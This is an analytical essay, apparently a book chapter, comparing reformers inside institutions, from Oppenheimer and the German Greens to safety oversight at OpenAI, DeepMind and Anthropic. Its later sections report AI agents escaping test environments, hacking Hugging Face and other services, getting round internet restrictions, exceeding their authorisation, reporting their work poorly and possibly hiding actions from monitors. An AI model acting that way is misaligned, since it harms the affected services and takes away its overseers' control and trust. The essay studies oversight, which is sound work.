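Claybrook and Pertschuk could at least appeal to the public, but two earlier reformers, David Lilienthal and Robert Oppenheimer, had to make their case in secret. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency Selznick studied. In 1946 they helped write a plan to put uranium mines and the dangerous stages of nuclear production under an international authority. The United States presented a modified version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

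Lilienthal then became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that produced American nuclear weapons, and Oppenheimer chaired its main committee of scientific advisers. Both helped to produce the weapons they had hoped to put under international control. The American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to well over a hundred by the end of 1949. Anyone in their posts would have faced the same pressure once the Soviet Union had refused the plan, so we can infer little from this about whether either man had changed his mind.

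A better test came after the first Soviet atomic explosion in August 1949. Several senators, the physicist Edward Teller and one of Lilienthal's fellow commissioners wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Oppenheimer's committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against the programme.

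They gave technical and moral reasons. Nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work, and the effort would take scarce reactor capacity from ordinary atomic weapons, which the committee wanted more of. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the new bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested asking other countries to promise not to build one.

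Lilienthal agreed, and the commission voted three to two against the crash programme. But the decision belonged to the president. Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him, and met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. Lilienthal stated his objections and left office two weeks later, as he had already planned.

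Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the project. He later explained that the new design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. The new design resolved his technical objection but not his moral one, since a bomb that worked could be used for genocide. He may have thought that Truman's decision had closed the moral question, or that the Soviet Union would build the bomb anyway. He also gave this explanation at a hearing on his loyalty, where he had reason to play down his opposition.

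That hearing took place in the spring of 1954. The commission had suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the previous December, and the charges against him included his resistance to the hydrogen bomb as well as his past links with communists. On 29 June, one day before the clearance was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one against restoring it. The majority cited his associations and what it called defects of character, and denied punishing him for his advice. But other scientists could see that the government had used his five-year-old advice as evidence against him. An official deciding whether to object, as in the calculations on the effectiveness trap, would have to allow for being punished years later. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision, saying the process had been flawed.

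Only one of the aims the two men brought into government lasted. This was civilian control of weapons production, which Congress had voted for before Lilienthal took office. It is also unclear what they would have gained by winning the argument in 1949. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of the modern type in 1955, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

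### The slow German exit

The German Greens had more bargaining power than any of these Americans, because the government would have lost its majority without them. They had demanded the immediate closure of nuclear power stations since founding their party in 1980. But they entered government in 1998 with less than 7 per cent of the vote, and Gerhard Schröder, the Social Democratic chancellor, wanted a phase-out that the electricity companies would accept without compensation from the state. Early in 1999 he blocked Trittin's plan for a quick ban on sending spent fuel abroad for reprocessing.

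The agreement of June 2000 gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. Companies could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones. Of the 19 reactors then operating, only two closed before the coalition lost power in 2005. Activists who had wanted all of them shut at once thought seven years in government had achieved very little.

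After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government reversed its 2010 extension of the reactors' lives. It closed eight of the remaining 17 reactors and set closing dates for the others, the last of them at the end of 2022. By then the Greens were back in government, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had put Germany's gas supply at risk. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered the last three reactors to run a few months longer, against the wishes of many Greens. The reactors closed on 15 April 2023.

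Germany's nuclear exit stayed close to the timetable that had disappointed activists in 2000. The youngest reactor, Neckarwestheim 2, began commercial operation in 1989, so its 32 years of operation would have ended in 2021. Germany completed the exit about two years later, despite the attempted extension.

It is hard to say how much credit the Greens deserve. Without Fukushima, some reactors would probably have run well into the 2030s. But France and Britain did not close their reactors after the accident, so the accident alone can't explain the German decision. Germany already had a law that ruled out new reactors, companies that had spent ten years planning for closure, and a large anti-nuclear movement that was marching again before the accident. The Greens' compromise helped produce the law and the companies' plans. The movement was older than the party and had kept going when Trittin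 told it to stay at home.

It is unclear whether the nuclear exit made Germans safer. It removed the risk of a reactor accident, but for some years coal plants generated part of the electricity that nuclear plants could have supplied, and coal smoke kills people every year.

### Would someone else have done the same?

None of these cases can show what another person would have done in the same post. Adams's rule might have been much the same under a transport official who had never met Nader. Separating the effect of the person from the effect of the post would require assigning people to office at random, which an Indian law came close to doing.

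Since the 1990s, India has reserved a third of village council head posts for women. Officials choose the councils by a rotating list unrelated to local politics, so reserved councils should otherwise resemble the rest. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 councils in two districts, one in West Bengal and one in Rajasthan. They used records of villagers' complaints to find out what men and women each wanted, then surveyed the wells, roads and other facilities the councils had built or repaired.

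Women in both districts complained about drinking water more often than men did, and the councils reserved for women provided more of it. In West Bengal they had built or repaired about 24 drinking-water facilities each, compared with 15 in other councils. In Rajasthan the figures were about 7.3 and 4.7. Reserved councils had better roads in West Bengal, where women complained about roads more than men did, but worse roads in Rajasthan, where men complained more. Greater diligence by female heads or more money would not explain this difference, because either should have improved roads in both places.

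Many people had expected the women's husbands to govern in their names. The new heads had less education and political experience than the men they were compared with, yet council work moved towards what women wanted. So the strongest version of the structural theories, in which the post alone determines what an official does, is wrong for at least one kind of office.

These women, though, were choosing how to use a budget the council already had, rather than trying to restrain a powerful industry. A well for one part of a village does not threaten anybody's business. The study shows that office-holders matter when they control the decision, and neither Claybrook on the lead time nor Lilienthal on the bomb had that control.

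### What separated the cases

| Reformers | Who could overrule them | Who defended the reform later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claybrook | Transportation secretary, Congress | Insurers, through the courts | Repealed in 1981, largely restored in 1984 |
| Pertschuk | Congress | Unions, the elderly, consumer groups | Children's rule lost, funeral rule kept |
| Lilienthal and Oppenheimer | The president | Nobody outside a small circle with access to secrets | Truman approved the hydrogen bomb |
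| German Greens | Social Democrats, later governments | Anti-nuclear movement and many voters | Weakened in 2010, restored in 2011, completed in 2023 |

How firmly these reformers held their positions does not explain their results. Pertschuk was the most stubborn and lost his main proposal, while Claybrook and Trittin gave way and eventually saw much of what they wanted happen. But when Oppenheimer gave way in 1951, he gained nothing by it.

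The reforms that came back after a defeat had supporters who did not depend on the reformer's job. State Farm could go to court and German protesters could march no matter who ran NHTSA or the environment ministry. These supporters also had something specific to defend. NHTSA had published its finding that air bags worked, and judges could require the next administration to answer it. The advice against the hydrogen bomb was just as carefully reasoned, but the government kept it secret for more than twenty years, and no law required Truman to answer it.

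Nader thought that reformers could protect themselves by bargaining before they accepted a post. *When Consumer 'Outsiders' Become 'Insiders'* reported Nader's survey of 60 former public-interest advocates in senior posts under Carter. Of the 28 who replied, 74 per cent had set no conditions before accepting. Of these, 41 per cent had since had a major judgement reversed by superiors, compared with 14 per cent of those who had set conditions.

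This large difference could be due to chance, because the second group must have contained only about seven people, one of whom suffered a reversal. If a third of all appointees suffered reversals whether or not they had set conditions, a group of seven would still include at most one of them about a quarter of the time. The appointees who could insist on conditions may also have been those the administration wanted most, and their superiors might have treated them better anyway. More than half of those asked did not reply.

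Even so, the survey has one advantage over the four cases because Nader did not choose people based on how their stories ended. Claybrook, Pertschuk, Oppenheimer and Trittin are famous for their public fights, and two of them served in the same administration. Historians write less about officials who quietly tightened a standard or quietly gave up. The folding stop sign on American school buses, which Claybrook counts among her achievements at NHTSA, did not lead to a Supreme Court case or to Nader asking her to resign.

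## What became of safety oversight at OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Nader advised reformers to set their conditions before accepting a post. The founders of two AI companies tried to set conditions for whole organisations. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind, their London company, to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 so that no shareholder could press it for profits. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company to take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control.

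### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that companies close to AGI would race each other and leave no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

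OpenAI itself would judge how close a rival was and whether it cared enough about safety, and nobody outside could enforce the promise. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise as a check on the company's incentives, along with a cap on shareholders' returns that reduced the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

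*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left out the 2018 OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise still held.

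Altman explained some of OpenAI's changes by pointing to GPT-2, a model the company had hesitated to release in full in 2019. He now called that worry misplaced, and said OpenAI had learned from the episode to release models step by step so that society could adjust. But the fact that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless is little evidence about a race between companies close to AGI, which was the worry behind the 2018 promise. OpenAI more likely dropped the promise because it had several strong rivals by 2026, and keeping the promise might have meant giving up the business.

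Critics have also noticed changes in OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the versions year by year and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence that did not mention safety. This is weak evidence that OpenAI became less committed to safety, because its 2018 Charter had already stated the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 version.

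### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors used it against Altman. They were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

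Toner gave some the following May. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. He had also tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. A law firm that the next board hired to review the affair concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts may be right, because directors who don't trust what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them.

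Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Many had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Others trusted Altman or resented the board for refusing to explain his removal. Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed. One of the new directors was Larry Summers, who had once told Elizabeth Warren that insiders never criticise other insiders.

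OpenAI's staff showed that the company could not do without Altman, much as Michels's Italian deputies showed voters that they were indispensable by giving up their seats in 1906. The board could legally dismiss Altman but could not make anyone stay and work for his successor. Any board would have faced this constraint, whatever its members believed, but these directors made their position worse by not giving their reasons. NHTSA had published its finding on air bags, and a court was able to enforce it years later. Toner did not give examples until six months after OpenAI's staff had sided with Altman.

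Toner and McCauley were removed without having changed their minds. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, but three days later he signed the staff letter and said he regretted his part. That reversal was too fast to be explained by a gradual drift in his views. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This return to his old position is what we would expect if he had given way because the company he had helped to found was likely to collapse.

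### Two teams that could not block a release

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

The wording promised a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of future growth. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, the team was due 20. Once the company had 1,000 units, the same 20 would be 2 per cent. The promise was therefore hardest to keep at the start, when chips were scarce, and would have become much easier within a few years. Former employees told reporters in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised amount.

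OODA Loop's *OpenAI begins training next AI model as it battles safety concerns* (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after Sutskever quit. Leike also resigned and said publicly that safety had lost out to products. Later that month the company announced that it was training its next model and that a new safety and security committee would oversee the work. Altman, the chief executive, was to lead the committee and would therefore oversee his own work.

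In Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that OpenAI could have kept the 20 per cent promise for most of its existence, but not as investment and competition grew. He said the leading companies were becoming more like big technology firms because they had to pay for the next generation of models, "not because the culture has changed". This explains why OpenAI wanted the chips for products, but not why it could not honour a promise that became less of a burden each year. Giving up during the hardest year looks more like a choice of priorities than a necessity.

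Whatever the cause, the departures are a case of selection. OpenAI lost the two people senior enough to argue with Altman about computing power. It moved the team's remaining members to other research groups, where some continued the same work.

A second team, Mission Alignment, fits this pattern less well. OpenAI created it in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. In February 2026, OpenAI moved the team's six or seven members to other jobs and made Achiam its chief futurist. The company called this a routine reorganisation. There is no public sign that the team had blocked anything or been refused resources it asked for, so its closure is weak evidence that OpenAI was removing people who resisted.

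### Rules with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under that version, the company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if its risk was high or lower. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and for further training. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The group reports to OpenAI's leaders and to the board's safety committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The leaders decide, and the board can overrule them.

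OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and reduced the levels to two. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly what it was doing, and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

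OpenAI's refusal to sell a model that helps people make a virus protects few people if a rival already sells a similar one, though a second supplier would reach new customers. And if every company promises only to be a little more careful than the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. With the exception, OpenAI is at least honest about a constraint it faces. It is still committed to its stricter rules unless a rival has departed from similar standards, and outsiders can check whether it follows them.

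Pressure from rivals was already affecting the tests these rules depend on. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, based on a Financial Times report from the same month, said that testers now had days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work. Shorter tests may find the same problems, but nobody outside the company could compare the results.

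The safety committee's power to stop a release became stronger on paper. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee, which Altman had led, into an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met its safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation legally required to consider its stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the new structure on condition that the safety committee stayed with the Foundation. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release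 even if the model meets OpenAI's published thresholds.

The committee's power to delay a model should be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the directors used in 2023, because a month's delay gives 700 employees much less reason to leave. But the committee depends on the company for its information, and bad information was Toner's main complaint. OpenAI has also published little about how the committee has used its power.

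Lawmakers have made OpenAI's promises harder to break. California now requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit that law and the European Union's rules, with its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Why OpenAI slowed down in 2026

That July, OpenAI first had to disrupt its own research in a situation that tested the framework. Its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped all research that let its frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece.

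Safety evaluations of another model, Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, gave a second reason for caution. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

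On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the attack and the Astra results, and said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". It told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

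One of the new rules gives safety staff the power to pause training or testing within minutes. Automatic monitors now watch the training and testing of the most capable models whenever these use tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Whoever wants to continue therefore has to show that it is safe, whereas at Morton Thiokol the engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was dangerous. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it watched.

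OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and announced that it would release the model anyway, with its most advanced hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the predecessor tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and built the second one around a failure it already knew about.

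About three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, it held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily is also more likely to push past a limit.

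| Decision | What staff had found | Events outside | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause announced on 18 August | Astra might have Critical hacking ability | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| September pause | An agent had got round internet restrictions | Reports of agents probing government websites | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | The model did not stay within its authorisation | A White House meeting due the next day | No date given |

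The July attack was probably the main cause of the first pause, since OpenAI stopped the riskiest research straight after it, weeks before the Astra results. Those results then prolonged Astra's delay, which is the best evidence that safety staff had real influence. They tested a model that had caused no scandal, and their findings triggered a rule the company had written well before. OpenAI did not invoke its exception for rivals.

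Reports conflict on when OpenAI's September training pause began, so it is unclear whether public pressure caused it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came just hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. If that count is right, the pause started around 20 September, and the reaction to the disclosure can't have caused it. Lawmakers had been pressing the company since the summer, however, and their pressure may have made it quicker to stop.

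Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. The company announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Safety staff, public relations and ordinary commercial judgement could all have played a part. A model that exceeds its instructions and gives a poor account of its work is a bad product, so even a company unconcerned about catastrophe might have held it back. A clearer test of the safety staff's power would be whether they could delay a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

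These delays were also modest. The two training pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, and neither stopped all the company's work. By comparison, OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, when it had fewer close rivals.

Outside reviewers have since found that the company's controls were weaker than it had believed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

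### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders had much less power than OpenAI's board, because they had already sold the company. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in early 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to an ethics board, but never published its members' names or its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the board ever stopped anything.

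The founders then spent years trying to win legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a charity-like structure because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little bargaining power. Its researchers could resign, but they would lose access to Google's computers. The company also lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year.

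This is one of the clearest cases of a structural constraint in the history of AI companies. The founders repeatedly asked for what they wanted, and an owner that did not need their consent refused. That refusal explains the result without assuming that their beliefs changed. In April 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed Google, the company merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. He now had far more influence over what Google built, but no prospect of taking the laboratory out of the company.

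Google DeepMind published its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and requires regular tests to warn before a model reaches one. When a model triggers a warning, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that policies of this type include conditions for halting development. But Google DeepMind's review bodies are all part of Google, whereas OpenAI's safety committee at least belongs to a separate foundation.

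Such policies do not guarantee that bad news comes out quickly. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies during a test of its abilities. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Did Hassabis and Altman change their minds?

Hassabis has moved furthest on military work. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025. In a post explaining the decision, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together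 on AI that supports national security.

Hassabis may have changed his mind in response to events. Since the 2018 promise, Russia had invaded Ukraine and China had become a serious competitor in AI. Other people who saw the same events also came to think that democracies needed military AI. But nearly 200 people at DeepMind, who knew as much about the technology as anyone, had signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to give up its military contracts. Hassabis differed from them mainly in being an executive of a company that wanted government customers. Without a record from before 2025 of what would have changed his mind, we can't tell whether a better argument or his position changed it.

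He has described himself as constrained on the pace of development. In January 2026 he told an interviewer at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. He risked little by saying this, since nobody expected such an agreement, but outsiders can now hold him to that condition.

Altman's public statements have moved back and forth. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In September 2026 he backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow down, and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).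 These reversals do not fit a steady drift in one direction. His return to caution followed a series of incidents at OpenAI. He may have learned from them, or they may simply have made caution politically useful.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). They argued that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate at each new level of capability, and that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones. They also said that the September pause had brought a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. If competition holds Altman back,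 he has good reason to want an authority that can bind his rivals too. The statement did not propose one, so OpenAI would judge its own compliance, as it did under the 2018 Charter.

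## Has Anthropic moved away from its founders' safety aims?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, and they still run it, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Several of them had worked on AI safety for years. They haven't had an owner refuse them independence, as DeepMind's founders did, or seen staff bring back a chief executive they had dismissed, as OpenAI's directors did. So if Anthropic has also given up its original aims, we can't blame an owner or a board that never shared them.

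### What did the founders promise?

Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei had worked on the dangers of AI since 2016 and that admirers credit him with pioneering OpenAI's GPT-3 project. He and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. He has since said in interviews that they expected larger models to keep getting more capable but did not expect size alone to make them safe. He also said it was more productive to build something of their own than to argue with somebody else's vision.

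Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the plan behind Anthropic a race to the top. Under this plan, a company that builds powerful AI carefully shows that it can be done, and its rivals copy its practices because they want the same recruits and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

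Amodei admits that the plan contains a conflict, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. Many early supporters thought Anthropic had resolved this by choosing not to lead. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and that Amodei held it back to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

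People still argue about whether that broke a promise. According to thezvi, Ruben Bloom, who works on the web forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. Supporters of the company later heard that it had never promised this. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders can't tell who remembers them correctly. Thezvi also makes a narrower complaint that is harder to dismiss, which is that Anthropic should have known people were making career decisions because they believed in this commitment, and there is no sign that anyone corrected them.

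### The policy of 2023

Later supporters had a written commitment from Anthropic. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first company safety policy of its kind. It set out numbered safety levels, modelled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that a level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be no more useful than a web search. A level 3 model could seriously help someone with basic technical knowledge. Each level required stronger protections, and if these were not ready Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

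The policy affected at least one launch. In February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready, might help people make biological weapons. He had strong commercial reasons not to delay, because he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and competitors were preparing models of their own. He still postponed the launch for nearly a week of tests, which found the model less capable than the staff had feared. Infobae, retelling a Bloomberg report, says he found the delay painful.

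Anthropic never had to decide whether to honour the promise to pause, and the promise had always included an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that the second version widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The exception therefore now covered ordinary competitors as well as clearly bad actors. Drift is made up of small steps like this one, which left the promise to pause in place but made it easier to escape.

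Some employees said the promise was much firmer than that. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to thezvi, some employees said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from hackers backed by foreign states.

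### What changed on 24 February 2026

Anthropic dropped this promise when it published version 3.0. GovAI compared the old and new versions clause by clause:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| Rivals | High safeguards by default, lower ones if rivals lack them | Lower safeguards by default, higher ones if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
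| Theft of models by states | Stronger security required at a later level | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher, with a duty to show that the risk is acceptable | Single threshold at two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year, with a duty to pursue Anthropic's own published goals |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for the next two levels | Safeguards for the next level |
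| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months on the overall danger, including some internal models |
| Targets | Required safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including the level 3 filters and security measures. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any rival whose safeguards worked better, if it could do so at a similar cost. A minor revision in April added that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, although the question had been whether it was required to pause.

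The change in the default matters most. The old policy required Anthropic to justify going below a high standard by pointing to a rival's actions. Now it can stay at the lower standard until another company raises its own first. If every company adopted the same rule, none would have to raise its safeguards.

GovAI's researchers disliked the new version at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would break. They also valued the Risk Reports, in which the company has to explain why it is going ahead with a model. But a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and the researchers doubted that a report could have the same effect if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and then defend the release.

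Anthropic also removed hacking from its written policy, though earlier versions had named it as an ability to watch. Within months hacking was the most urgent danger in the industry. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models threatened banks, infrastructure and national security. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later said the delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. So executives used their own judgement to delay a model over a danger that their policy no longer mentioned. That supports the case for flexible rules, at least while the people applying them want to be careful.

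### Holden Karnofsky's change of position

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published his views before he joined the company, so his case is an unusually good test of the explanations for accommodation. In 2023 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI with the wrong goals would end up running the world if developers built it soon. In a later report he described rules like those in the RSP as "if-then commitments" and wrote that companies would delay a model if they needed time to get protections ready. He also proposed escape clauses in that report for companies whose rivals refused to follow the rules.

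He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the RSP and joined full time in January 2025. By February he was pushing for what became version 3.0. When Anthropic published it a year later, he gave several reasons for supporting it.

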